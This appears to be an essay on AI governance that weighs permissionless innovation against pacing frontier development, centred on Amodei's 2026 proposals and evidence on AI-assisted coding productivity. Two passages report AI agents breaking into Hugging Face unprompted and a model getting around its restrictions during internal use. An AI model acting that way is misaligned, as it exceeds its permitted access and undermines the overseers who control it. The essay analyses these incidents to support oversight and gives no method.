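The investor Marc Andreessen wrote in *The Techno-Optimist Manifesto* (2023) that "any deceleration of AI will cost lives", and called deaths that a suppressed AI system could have prevented a form of murder. Altman made a milder version of the argument in October 2026. He said the world should "accept some bad things happening" in return for AI's benefits, according to *Sam Altman Says the World Is Going to Have to Suffer* (Tangermann, 2026). *OpenAI's Sam Altman says AI benefits justify accepting some risks* (Revell, 2026) reports that he was responding to Anthropic's call for slower development, and that the bad things he meant included misuse, scams and hacks.

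Advocates of building first make a serious point that people notice the victims of a harmful release more readily than the victims of a delay. A data leak has a date, a culprit and angry customers, but when a patient dies a year before a treatment becomes available, neither the patient nor the family ever learns that an earlier release would have helped. Officials and companies get blamed for causing harm but hardly ever for delaying help, so they have a reason to wait too long.

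Some delays also produce no new knowledge. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) give the example of the Pfizer-BioNTech Covid vaccine. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) held a key meeting on whether to authorise it almost a month after the company announced its trial results. Covid was killing more than a thousand Americans a day at the time. MacAskill and Moorhouse suggest the delay may have been partly due to a rule that the FDA give at least 15 days' public notice of such meetings. The agency's scientists had data to review, but any delay caused by the notice period did not make the vaccine safer.

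An invented example shows how to weigh the two kinds of victim. Suppose a treatment would save 1,000 lives a year. A further six-month study has a 5% chance of finding a hidden flaw that would otherwise kill *N* people. Waiting for the study costs 500 lives, and it saves an average of 0.05 × *N*. The study is therefore worth the wait only if

0.05 × *N* > 500, or *N* > 10,000.

So waiting to make sure can lead to more deaths than going ahead. But hidden flaws on that scale do occur. In 1960 and 1961, FDA reviewer Frances Kelsey refused to approve the sedative thalidomide without better evidence, while other countries allowed it. The drug caused severe malformations in thousands of children.

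Andreessen's version is too broad because it covers "any" slowdown. The argument works only when someone is waiting for the particular thing being delayed. A three-day check of Moltbook's database would not have delayed any medicine. And as Hassabis argued, specialised systems like AlphaFold did not have to wait for general ones.

Hassabis's point has become weaker as general models have started to do research themselves. Slowing them would now probably delay some treatments, though it is very hard to estimate how many. People who object to delay because of the harm it does should still say what the benefit is, who is waiting for it and how long the check would take. For many consumer applications, nobody would suffer much from a week's wait.

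### Permissionless innovation

Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, an American free-market think tank, champions permissionless innovation, the idea that society does best when inventors don't need approval in advance. In R Street Institute's *Weekend Interview*, he contrasts it with the precautionary principle, which he describes as a "mother, may I" approach to policy. The Mercatus Center's profile *Adam Thierer* calls his book *Permissionless Innovation* foundational. R Street Institute's *The high price of regulating AI* summarises his rule as letting people experiment unless a technology poses a concrete and near-term threat, and using specific laws to deal with specific abuses.

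Thierer (2025) applied this argument to AI in *Submitted Statement of Adam Thierer*, his testimony to a committee of the US House of Representatives. He said that America lets people try new things before regulating them, while Europe regulates first and treats entrepreneurs as guilty until they prove their innocence. More than 1,000 AI bills were pending across the United States, and he wanted Congress to override many state rules on how companies develop AI. Under his proposal, states could still punish harmful uses afterwards under their general laws.

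He is particularly worried about small companies, and quotes the remark that "paperwork favors the powerful". This is his best point against compulsory investigation. Meta can hire lawyers to complete an impact assessment, but one person with a coding agent can't. A rule meant to make everyone think first might therefore leave development to large companies, which would not necessarily think any harder.

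Thierer's historical evidence is weaker. He credits American dominance in computing to decisions in the 1990s to leave the internet largely unregulated. That may well have helped, but the United States also had more venture capital and a large single market, and comparing it with Europe can't separate these causes. Italy's response to ChatGPT supports his faith in existing law, because Italy used a general privacy law to restrict the chatbot within months of its release. But that law belongs to the European style of regulation he criticises.

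Anyone who proposes letting people build until someone shows harm also has to explain who will look for that harm. A builder who never investigates has nothing to report, and outsiders often learn of a problem only after the product has users. Thierer relies on the law to discourage harm by punishing it afterwards, which in the earlier model means raising *h*. The two-hour project had a 30% chance of being bad. If courts made the builder pay for all 100 hours of harm that a bad release does to other people, the 10-hour investigation would be well worth the builder's time, and no official would need to ask for it.

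If the builder's entire savings would cover only 20 hours of harm, investigating is worth 0.3 × (2 + 20) = 6.6 hours to the builder, less than the 10 it takes. Economists call people "judgment-proof" when they can't pay for the harm they cause. Cheap building produces more such people, because someone with no money can now reach a million users. So punishing harm afterwards works best on big companies and worst on many of the small builders Thierer most wants to free. Compulsory insurance would help, because an insurer would have a reason to investigate before offering cover, but the builder would then need the insurer's permission.

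Thierer's case for building first applies mostly to less capable models, because he makes a partial exception for the most capable ones. He wants Congress to keep the states from regulating them, but he also wants a federal standards agency and its AI centre to oversee their safety and security, with more authority and funding if Congress chooses.

### AI as normal technology

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, suggest that society can often allow quick building if it places checks at later stages. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they treat invention, product development and adoption as separate stages. They count electricity and the internet as normal technologies, so "normal" doesn't mean trivial. They contrast their view with utopian and dystopian visions, in which they think AI is seen as something like a separate species.

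When one company invents a new language model, another may use it to develop a program that drafts doctors' notes. The program affects patients when a hospital adopts it and changes how its doctors work. The hospital already has rules about records and mistakes, and it knows things about its patients that the model's developer can't know. Narayanan and Kapoor think society can govern most of AI's consequences at the adoption stage, as it has with other technologies.

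Narayanan and Kapoor also doubt that developers could prevent misuse in advance. A request for a persuasive email could come from a marketer or a fraudster, and the model has no information to distinguish them. Defences such as email filters can act on the fraud itself. Narayanan and Kapoor would rather build resilience, society's ability to withstand harm and recover from it, than restrict access to powerful models. They fear that restrictions would concentrate power in a few companies and leave everyone exposed if the restrictions failed.

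This position is more careful than "build first, fix later" because someone still investigates a product before people come to depend on it. It fits hospitals, banks and courts well, but it fits Moltbook badly because no institution stood between Schlicht and the public to decide whether to adopt the site. Criminals also adopt new tools, and they do so without any compliance review. For a model that can break into well-protected systems, governing adoption mostly means getting defenders to use it first. Altman proposes something like this when he says people should quickly use new models to secure widely shared software and critical infrastructure. He describes such resilience as an extension of iterative deployment.

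oliviahelens, in *AI is Not Normal Technology*, suspects that the essay is popular because people would like it to be true. That may explain its readership, but MacAskill and Moorhouse give a better reason for doubt. They expect AI that can do research to compress a century of technological progress into less than a decade, while human beings go on thinking and holding meetings at their usual speed. They compare this to living through the last hundred years of invention while awake for only an hour and forty minutes a day. Institutions normally learn by trial and error, and they would no longer have time to.

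The two sides agree that institutions are slow. Narayanan and Kapoor conclude that AI's effects will be slow too, because they depend on adoption, while MacAskill and Moorhouse conclude that institutions will fall behind. Which of them is right probably depends on the effect. A new program can't help a hospital until the hospital adopts it, but someone could use AI to break into the hospital's computers even if the hospital has adopted no AI itself.

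Narayanan and Kapoor want AI policy to centre on resilience. Their position is more demanding than it first appears because much of the protection meant to make quick building tolerable is not yet in place. Hospitals, courts and security teams will probably need years to build it, while OpenAI went from one major model to the next in eight weeks.

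## The case for pacing: slowing capabilities so that safeguards can keep up

Pacing the frontier is one answer to the gap between slow institutions and fast-improving models. *How to pace the US frontier* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) defines this as "moderating the time at which AIs above a specified capability level are developed", either in one country or internationally.

An invented example shows how pacing differs from a pause. Suppose a company can train six frontier models a year but can work out good safeguards for only four, so it falls two models behind every year. A six-month pause would give it time to safeguard two more. That clears one year's backlog, but the company starts falling behind again as soon as it resumes training. Pacing would hold it to four models a year for as long as the problem lasted. Stopping would mean training no new models until someone could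 show they were safe. (The example makes pacing look easier than it is, because it assumes that someone can tell when a model's safeguards are good enough.)

### The 2023 pause letter

The Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works on the dangers of powerful technologies, published the open letter *Pause Giant AI Experiments* in March 2023, about a week after OpenAI released its GPT-4 model. The letter called for every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. Laboratories and independent experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and governments would step in if the laboratories refused to pause. More than 30,000 people signed, including Elon Musk and the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio.

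No leading laboratory paused. Google announced in May that it was training Gemini, its competitor to GPT-4, and Musk launched his own AI company, xAI, in July. Altman complained that the letter lacked technical detail about where a pause was needed. The letter led far more people to argue about AI's dangers, but it doesn't seem to have slowed AI development.

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, still thinks a pause made little sense in 2023. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026), he says the question was always what anyone would do with the extra time. Models at the time couldn't act coherently as agents and weren't capable of much deception or hacking. He compares studying their alignment (whether an AI system's goals and behaviour match what people intend) to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria.

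This is a good answer to people who wanted the time for laboratory research, but the signatories also wanted rules and outside checks. Governments didn't need a dangerous model to start hiring inspectors. Amodei himself argues that slowing down now would give the public more time to deliberate, which was also true in 2023. Still, if a pause had ended in September 2023, developers would have had three years to resume the race, so the pause would probably have mattered only if the rules had outlasted it.

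### The employees' statement

In late July 2026, employees of frontier AI companies took up the idea in *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). At least 1,171 of them signed it, including Amodei, OpenAI's chief scientist Jakub Pachocki, Meta AI's chief scientist Shengjia Zhao and senior people at Google.

The signatories' argument starts from the leading companies' belief that they may be close to having AI do the work of AI researchers. Nobody knows how much that would speed up progress, but capabilities might grow faster than people can understand or control them. Society may then need more time to deal with new risks and strengthen oversight. Each company and country is under pressure not to slow down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone together. The signatories therefore asked the US government to support an international effort to develop "the technical and governance tools"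 for doing so. One such tool might be a way to confirm that a rival's data centre isn't secretly training a more powerful model.

The signatories asked for the ability to slow down but didn't ask anyone to do so yet. This probably helped the statement attract people who disagree about how soon slowing will be necessary. It also made signing easy, since no signatory was asking their own employer to give anything up. Some wanted more than the statement asked for. John Schulman, chief scientist of the AI company Thinking Machines, commented that he would like laboratories to start designing these mechanisms voluntarily, before the government got involved. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that going slower would help but "no individual actor is willing to stop unilaterally".

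These people make their living from the technology and see unreleased models before anyone else, so their worry deserves more weight than most. It is good evidence that insiders expect automated research soon, but much weaker evidence about whether governments can build the tools.

### Amodei's September essay

Amodei's position changed over the summer. In June he was mainly worried about the pacing problem. *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares political institutions to Treebeard, the talking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. At that time he wanted the government to make companies test their models for dangers such as cyberattacks, biological weapons and automated research, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). By 12 September, when he published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, he no longer thought that speeding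 up the safeguards would be enough.

Amodei gives two reasons. The first is that AI had been advancing much faster since roughly the summer, mostly because AI systems were doing more of the work of building the next ones. The second is the break-in at Hugging Face, which a large group of OpenAI's agents carried out without anyone asking them to. Amodei accepts that the attack hurt no one and did little damage. But he argues that a more capable group with the same faults could have done catastrophic damage, and he worries that within 6 to 12 months such a group could take over much of the internet.

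That forecast concerns systems that didn't exist yet, and he could easily be wrong about the date. But his argument depends only on the weaker claim that capabilities were growing faster than developers were learning to prevent this kind of behaviour.

Amodei also has an answer now to his question about the extra time. He says current models are full of information about how to build AI well and how it goes wrong, so researchers finally have something worth studying. If slowing down gave them "even an extra year or two" before models reach critical levels of capability, he believes they could greatly reduce the risk. He proposes three steps, which needn't happen strictly in order:

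- Embedded evaluators. Each frontier company would give outside evaluators, such as METR, the same kind of access as its employees. They would check that the company kept its safety commitments, report incidents, and help assess how it trains its models as well as the finished products. Anthropic committed to this at once.
- Coordination among democracies. Companies in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. They would need government help, because competition law generally stops rivals from agreeing to hold back their products.
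- Global coordination. Democratic governments would seek agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as each side could verify that the other was complying.

The later steps depend on the first. If a company promises to train more slowly, its competitors have to take its word for it unless someone independent can see what is running on its computers. Ordinary testing before release can't provide that visibility. OpenAI's long-running model got around its restrictions while only the company's own staff were using it, and a tester who first saw the model just before its release would have had no way of knowing.

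### The November proposals for a law

On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei turned the plan into an outline for legislation. He names five principles in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), and Michael Parekh's newsletter post *Dario's 'Pacing 2.0'* (2026) summarises what each would require:

- Risk assessment. A company would assess the risks every time it started training a frontier model or using one internally, as well as before release. It would have to disclose serious incidents.
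- Testing and auditing. The government or licensed outside testers would test each model, and they could block its release or its training.
- Embedded evaluators. The law would require what Anthropic had begun voluntarily.
- A speed limit on recursive self-improvement. A company would have to wait before using a much more capable model to help build the next one.
- Pacing the frontier. Once a model passed a set level of capability, the company couldn't train or deploy it without matching improvements in safety and security.

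The rules would apply only to the handful of companies at or near the frontier, which decide what everyone else can build. This deals with much of Thierer's worry about paperwork, since one person with a coding agent would have none to fill in. For the same reason, the rules would have done nothing about Moltbook.

Amodei wants federal law to be "a floor rather than a ceiling", so that states could go further in most areas, as Lotz (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*. A company that obeyed the law could still be sued if its carelessness caused harm. Thierer agrees that Washington should oversee the most capable models, but he wants to keep the states out.

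### What the speed limit would restrict

Recursive self-improvement means AI systems doing a growing share of the work of building their successors. Amodei points out that it comes in degrees. Companies have used AI for years to make their chips do arithmetic more efficiently and to write code that filters training data. The most extreme form is what he calls full recursive self-improvement, in which a model builds its successor, which then builds its own, without any human understanding what is going on. He says AI can't do this yet but may be able to soon, and that it would be dangerous for any company to try.

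His speed limit separates the two with a waiting period of perhaps 60 to 90 days at first, which a government agency could extend. During that time a company couldn't use a significantly more capable model to improve the capabilities of future frontier models. Suppose a company finishes such a model on 1 March and the wait is 60 days. Its researchers can't ask the new model to design experiments or write training code for its successor until 30 April, but they can keep using the previous model for that work.

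The wait would let people examine a model before it influences the next one. If the new model tends to work around restrictions, for example, researchers might discover this before it has written much of the code for its successor. A company might try to escape the rule by making many small upgrades, none of them "significant", so the agency would have to track their combined effect.

The wait alone would delay AI progress by much less than Amodei hopes. Gould and Bostock (2026), in *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days*, put the rule into a model of AI progress made by the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group. A 60-day wait delayed artificial superintelligence (ASI) by about four months, and a 14-day wait delayed it by 37 days. The effect is small because research continues with the older AI model, which is only slightly worse. These figures come from one model of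 a process nobody has observed, but the reason behind them is convincing, and four months is far short of a year or two. Most of the remaining time would have to come from the fifth principle, under which a company without adequate safeguards could wait indefinitely.

### Anthropic's own measures

Anthropic also took several steps without waiting for a law. For 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research on improving future models' capabilities, though Parekh notes that safety and security work can continue. It also postponed pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, for its next model from November to January at the earliest. Constantin (2026), in *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit*, reports that the company will use the time to improve the model's alignment and protect its weights from theft.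 If Amodei isn't satisfied by January, the delay will continue. He says no security incident caused the delay.

The company has also stopped general releases of new frontier models until it improves the classifiers that detect misuse. It had already moved dozens of technical staff from capabilities to alignment, security and safeguards, and is now moving more than 100 others, including some of its most senior capability researchers. These transfers may matter as much as the delay. In the example at the start of this section, a company that moves researchers from training to safeguards might make five models and safeguard all five, because it would train fewer models and safeguard more.

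Fourteen days is less than a quarter of the shortest wait Amodei wants for the industry. BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI improving itself* (2026) presents the gap as a sign of pressure from investors and competitors. Amodei calls the wait an experiment, says it may get longer, and argues that six weeks is "very substantial" when American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He has a point about the six weeks, but the 14 days look more like a demonstration that the rule is workable, because a company probably needs some of that time to test a new model anyway.

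### How other companies and the White House responded

Anthropic's competitors received the September essay more warmly than the 2023 letter. Altman replied that "we need to pace the frontier" and that OpenAI would also give independent evaluators employee-like access (Reece, 2026, *Pacing the frontier*). Musk answered "Dario is right" (Grech, 2026, *Dario Is Right*). Hassabis and Microsoft's chief executive, Satya Nadella, agreed too, but Jensen Huang, head of the chip company Nvidia, was opposed (Parekh, 2026, *'All Together Now' in AI*).

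Since agreeing, OpenAI has brought in evaluators, and its later proposal for limits on superintelligence closely resembles Amodei's fifth principle. Both the proposal and the principle need a measure of capability that competitors will accept. Amodei credits OpenAI with a new candidate, perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. It might work as a warning that a model is much stronger than the last one, but it can't show whether the model is safe.

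It is harder to find evidence that agreement has changed the pace of AI development. Musk also signed the 2023 letter and started an AI company that same year. Constantin notes that, the day before Amodei proposed his speed limit, Google DeepMind credited self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models. A chief executive can, without hypocrisy, want a limit on everyone and still use every method the current rules allow, so endorsements are poor evidence of what a company will do.

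President Trump rejected pacing within days, saying it would give China an advantage, and on 14 September he called the premise a "sick conspiracy". Yet on 29 September he and six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and oversight by company boards. Open Magazine's *Super Intelligence, Safety Promises* describes four layers of oversight, including internal and external audits, and reports that the White House was considering whether to make the commitments binding.

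Amodei says the Accord advocated steps similar to embedded evaluators. But an external audit can be a weaker check if the auditors only visit occasionally and read what the company gives them. The Accord also offers little support for his plan on pace. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." The companies got the government to endorse checks on how they build AI, but the meeting's overall message was that they should build it quickly.

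### Who should set the pace

Dave Karpf, who studies technology and politics at George Washington University, also objects to the policing. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) grants that Amodei is sincere and that commercial competition makes AI more dangerous. But he argues that the proposals all benefit Anthropic, which would abandon them when they got in its way. Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, and Karpf notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the sale.

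Karpf's most specific criticism is of embedded evaluators. Amodei compares them to the supervisors who work inside banks, but Karpf replies that the government requires those supervisors to be there and can impose heavy fines. An evaluator at Anthropic would have no such power. Karpf also asks who would pay the evaluators. He has seen Anthropic advertise entry-level jobs at around $400,000 a year, and an evaluator with the same skills earning about $80,000 would eventually apply for one. If Anthropic's backers matched staff salaries, the evaluators would depend on the people they were judging. He expects a relationship like the one between Enron, the American energy company that collapsed in 2001 after hiding its debts, and Arthur Andersen, the accounting firm that approved Enron's accounts while earning large fees from it.

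Amodei's November proposals address part of this. He now wants the law to require evaluators, and wants testers who can block a release or a training run. Banking has a partial solution to the salary problem. The Office of the Comptroller of the Currency places examiners inside the largest American banks and pays them from fees the banks must pay by law, so a bank can't cut off the salary of an examiner who annoys it. But American supervisors also had legal force and staff inside large banks before the 2008 financial crisis, and still missed much of what was coming.

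For now, Karpf is mostly right about the evaluators, because Anthropic invited them and could ask them to leave. They are still useful for finding problems a company would want to know about, but least useful when the company already knows about a problem and wants to go ahead anyway.

Karpf wants the government to decide. Landemore (2026), in *Let The People Set The Pace Of Frontier AI*, prefers a citizens' assembly that represents humanity's diversity and is independent of both AI companies and national governments. This would extend Gebru's argument for consultation to everyone the technology affects. An assembly would struggle to judge each new model, since its members would need weeks to learn what the model does and a newer one might be out by the time they voted. It could instead decide how much risk people are willing to accept and leave experts to work out which models exceed that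 limit.

### Whether the measures are enough

Zvi Mowshowitz accepts much of the legislative programme. In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* (Mowshowitz, 2026), he strongly agrees that states should stay free to regulate frontier AI and that companies should remain liable for harm, but he disagrees with the theory behind Anthropic.

Amodei calls that theory the race to the top. Anthropic adopts a responsible practice, and other companies copy it because they want the same employees and customers. For example, when candidates choose Anthropic because of some safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. After a few have done so, he says, those companies almost always become more interested in the practice. The theory works best if Anthropic is in the lead, and Amodei admits that leading also speeds up the field.

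Mowshowitz thinks the trade isn't worth it, because Anthropic's best practice is "still woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. If he is right, other companies are being drawn into a faster race, and the safeguards they copy in return won't work. He also points out that, by Amodei's own account, a company can set an example from second place. Amodei replies that it has less influence there. The recruitment story supports Amodei on cheap, visible practices, but it doesn't show that competitors would copy an expensive one, such as holding back a finished model for three months.

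Amodei and Mowshowitz disagree most about how hard the problem is. Amodei believes that with the right choices people can make AI's risks "very small". Mowshowitz says Amodei asserts this more than he argues for it. Mowshowitz grants that careful engineering deals with most of the dangers of today's systems, but nobody has yet tested it on a system much more intelligent than the engineers.

### Those who want development to stop

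If careful engineering can't make superintelligence safe in the time available, slowing down a little only delays the same outcome. The Swedish mathematician Olle Häggström compares AI development to driving at 90 kilometres an hour through thick fog near the Grand Canyon. He had thought Amodei wanted to slow to 50, but after the November essay he changed his estimate to 85 (Häggström, 2026, *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*).

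He supports this with arithmetic. If six more generations of Anthropic's models lead to one that nobody can control, and no progress happens during each 14-day wait, the waits add up to 84 days. Gould and Bostock estimate less than half that for the same rule, partly because research continues during the wait in their model.

The calculation is a good objection to the 14 days but not to Amodei's whole plan, which would also stop companies from training models they couldn't make safe. Häggström's deeper objection is moral. He thinks anyone on course to destroy the world should take any chance to delay it, whatever their competitors do. Amodei would agree if he thought Anthropic was on that course, since he writes that the company would stop if it came to believe AI couldn't be built safely. In his commentary on *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Downes (2026) quotes Anthropic as saying that a pause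 by one laboratory "would change who the front-runner is" without creating the wider deliberation that is missing.

In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) sets out the AI Futures Project's more detailed plan for stopping. The United States would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to buy time and show China that it was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. American companies would resume only if the talks failed and China seemed determined to race regardless, and they would then go as slowly as they could without losing.

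Amodei calls stopping "both infeasible and undesirable". He doesn't want authoritarian states to build powerful AI first, he expects great benefits from it, and he thinks people can build it safely. But his concern about authoritarian states also applies to his own plan, which is to gain an extra year or two by slowing down. According to Parekh, Amodei says American companies are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones, so a slowdown of that length would use up the whole lead if China kept going at its present speed.

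Lifland and colleagues argue that slowing American AI development would also slow China's to some extent. Chinese companies learn partly by training their models on the outputs of American ones, and they could also steal American models and methods, so if American models improved more slowly, there would be less to copy. Amodei prefers to protect the American lead by restricting China's access to advanced chips. Either approach might extend a lead of several months to a year or so, but neither is likely to provide the many years that Lifland thinks people need to make the risk very small. That is why Lifland thinks an agreement with China is probably necessary, and why Amodei includes one as one of three steps.

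## Do AI tools lead people to build more and check less?

If building takes less effort with AI, we would expect people to build things they would otherwise not have built, check each one less, and think less about whom it might affect. Researchers have good measurements of how much people build, less complete ones of how well they check, and almost none of how much they think about consequences. Most of the evidence comes from programming, because programmers adopted AI early and their tools record nearly everything they do.

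### More code, but less growth in finished software

In *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026) studied more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a site for storing and sharing code. They matched each developer who adopted an AI tool with one who had been similarly active in the same week a year earlier, when fewer people had such tools. Developers who had adopted everything from autocomplete to agents that work unattended wrote about 17 times as many lines of code. They made 2.8 times as many commits (saved sets of related changes), but worked on only 1.5 times as many projects and published 1.3 times as many releases.

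The gains shrink because people still have to review code, combine it and release it. Demirer and colleagues estimate that the elasticity of substitution between AI's output and human effort is 0.25, which means that extra code does little to replace the human work that follows it. A one-step version of their model, with equal weights chosen for illustration, gives finished output as

*Y* = (½*C*⁻³ + ½*H*⁻³)^(−1/3),

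where *C* is the amount of code, *H* is the human effort that goes into finishing it, and both start at 1. (The exponent comes from (0.25 − 1)/0.25 = −3.) If code rises to 2.8 and human effort stays the same, output rises by 24%. Even with unlimited code it would rise by only 26%. A team in this position can hire more reviewers, find better tools for reviewing, or start waving changes through.

Companies show a similar pattern. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared firms that adopted AI at different times, using 300 million records of coding, task tracking and meetings from 718 firms. After a firm adopted AI agents, its engineers wrote 30% more lines of code and submitted 23% more pull requests (sets of changes that colleagues review before adding them to a project). The number of tasks the firm completed did not clearly rise, and Chen and Stratton rule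 out an increase of more than 12%.

In *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents*, Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva (2026) estimate that Microsoft engineers who took up AI coding agents in early 2026 merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have. They caution that merging more pull requests is not the same as delivering more value.

These increases are much smaller than those on GitHub, where pull requests rose to 2.5 times their earlier level. This is probably partly because Chen and Stratton average over whole firms, including engineers who hardly used the tools, and because Microsoft's engineers already had older AI tools before the agents arrived. The GitHub figure combines the effects of every generation of tools.

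More apps are reaching the public too. *The Vibe Coding Effect?* (Tilley, 2026) reports that 235,800 new apps appeared in Apple's App Store in the first quarter of 2026, 84% more than a year earlier. Downloads grew only 3% in 2025 and 2% so far in 2026, according to TechSpot (2026), which also reports that people with little or no coding experience are driving the surge in new apps. Demirer and colleagues looked at four marketplaces, including Apple's and Google's, and found that total use of new apps in their first three months had not risen in any of the four. A growing share of new apps failed to reach even a modest audience.

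This makes the ease of building apps less worrying, because an app with no users harms hardly anyone. But a few apps find huge audiences within days, as Moltbook did, and figures for total use provide little information about them.

App stores also leave out software that organisations make for themselves. *The Customer Is the Builder* (Malo, Yu and Qiu, 2026) cites a McKinsey survey from May and June 2026, with 1,719 responses, in which 32% said their organisation had decided against buying at least one piece of software because it could build what it needed with coding agents. A company that builds its own payroll software has to find faults itself, without the benefit of other customers having already found them. The survey provides no evidence on how reliable these tools are.

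### Work that nobody would otherwise have done

Higher output doesn't by itself show that people are building things they otherwise wouldn't have, since they might just be finishing existing plans sooner. In August 2025, Anthropic (2025) surveyed 132 of its own engineers and researchers and interviewed 53 of them. On average, they estimated that 27% of the work they did with Claude, the company's AI model, would not have happened without it. They also said they used Claude in 59% of their work, which implies that roughly a sixth of all their work would not have happened without it.

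The 27% figure is a rough estimate. Respondents to Anthropic's *Claude at Work Survey* chose between five bands, the lowest being 0–20%. If the analysts counted each answer as the middle of its band, someone who had done no extra work would have counted as 10%. The respondents were also not anonymous, worked for the company that makes Claude, and may have been more enthusiastic about Claude than colleagues who ignored the survey.

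Engineers said the extra work included interactive dashboards, small tools, and exploratory work that would have taken too much effort by hand. This fits the argument that people build more when tools make building easier. But engineers also mentioned documentation and testing, so some of the extra work was checking that people used to skip.

The interviews also bear on the worry that a company able to build everything will never hold the meeting where someone might object. One engineer said that building, scheduling meetings and revising used to take a couple of weeks, but could now be done in a working session of a couple of hours with colleagues there to comment. In that case colleagues still met, and the meeting probably went better because they had something to look at. Another employee said they now took 80–90% of their questions to Claude. Claude can explain how to build a feature,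 but a colleague might also have asked why anyone wanted it.

Newer data suggest that much of the extra work isn't very valuable. METR (2026) surveyed 349 technical workers between February and April 2026. The median respondent said AI made their work three times as fast. The median estimate of the increase in value was lower, between 1.4 and 2 times, depending on how the question was worded.

METR suspects that people drift towards tasks that have become quick to do. Suppose a researcher works 40 hours a week. With AI, she finishes her usual 40 hours of analysis in 20, and spends the other 20 making dashboards that would have taken 80 hours by hand. She has done 120 hours' worth of work in 40, so she is three times as fast. But if an hour's worth of dashboards is only a quarter as useful as an hour's worth of analysis, the value of her work has grown by a factor of 1.5, from the equivalent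 of 40 hours of analysis to 60.

Only about 2% of the people METR emailed replied, so the sample may be unusual. METR examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain in value on two or more questions. It could see public work from two of them and was confident that both had overstated their gains.

An unimportant dashboard may still be carefully built and harmless. The survey supports the claim that tools that make work easier lead people to do things they would once have judged not worth the effort, but it doesn't show that anyone else is worse off.

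### People misjudge how much time they save

METR has a particular reason to distrust such estimates. In early 2025 it ran a randomised trial with 16 experienced open-source developers, who listed 246 tasks on projects they knew well. For each task, METR randomly decided whether they could use AI. The tasks took 19% longer with AI, but the developers believed afterwards that it had made them about 20% faster.

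Before METR's trial, the best-known figure on AI and productivity was a speedup measured in a single exercise. According to *Vibe Coding* (2026), GitHub's own researchers had 95 developers build a small web server, and those using the company's AI tool finished 55% faster. The tasks in METR's trial were much closer to ordinary work, but its sample was small, and the confidence interval for the slowdown ran from 2% to 39%.

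A follow-up by METR did not find the earlier slowdown again. It began in August 2025 with newer tools, 57 developers and more than 800 tasks, and METR published the results in February 2026. METR (2026) reports that ten developers from the original trial took 18% less time with AI, with an interval from 38% less to 9% more. The 47 new developers took 4% less, with an interval from 15% less to 9% more. Neither result rules out that AI made no difference, but METR thinks the true speedup was probably larger, because the people and tasks that AI helped most were missing from the study.

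Many developers declined to take part because they no longer wanted to work without AI, even for pay. METR had also cut the pay from $150 an hour to $50. Between 30% and 50% of those who took part said they held back some tasks because they didn't want to risk having to do them without AI. One developer finished none of the tasks for which METR had ruled out AI. Others worked on something else while an agent was running, which made it hard to measure how long a task had taken.

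Some of this also affected the original trial. In *I was one of the developers in the @METR_Evals study*, a participant describes holding back important or daunting tasks, and large open-ended ones where AI might have helped more. The 19% figure may therefore have made even the early tools look worse than they were.

The misjudgement may have outlasted the slowdown, but there is little direct evidence of this. The only study METR knows of that compared developers' estimates with their own measured times is its own trial with 16 developers. Wider research on coding assistants is consistent with a continuing misjudgement. *Fragmented Markers, Mixed Results* (Wittig, 2026) reviewed this research and found that positive effects were more common when researchers asked people for their impressions than when they used objective measures. The studies used 187 different measures of productivity in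 total, so their results are hard to combine.

Overconfidence would strengthen the incentive to skip investigation. In the earlier model, a builder who expects a project to take 2 hours has no selfish reason to spend 10 investigating it. If the project takes 40 hours, investigating would have saved time on average, but the builder skipped it because of the wrong estimate.

### How closely people check

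Code review inside companies seems to have become more work. In Chen and Stratton's data, reviews took longer and had more comments after agents arrived, and reviewers sent back a larger share of changes for revision. Reviewers who approved code without checking it would not produce this pattern, although they may have had worse code to correct.

In *Does Working with AI Agents Change How Developers Code, Test, and Review?*, Awan (2026) followed 669 developers on 103 public projects before and after they began working with agents. Reviews became faster, less detailed and more permissive. But the same happened among 228 developers on projects with no agent activity, so Awan attributes it to wider changes in software development. Three measures of testing improved more among the developers who worked with agents, and their pull request descriptions became 77% longer.

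Awan concludes that working with agents did not make developers put in less effort. The testing results are good evidence for this, but the longer descriptions are weaker evidence because an agent can write one in seconds.

The finding about reviews depends on whether the comparison projects were free of AI. Murphy-Hill and colleagues point out that researchers who rely on public traces of AI can mistake hidden use for no use. If developers on the comparison projects were also using AI, it could have made reviewers more permissive on all the projects, and Awan's comparison would have missed the effect.

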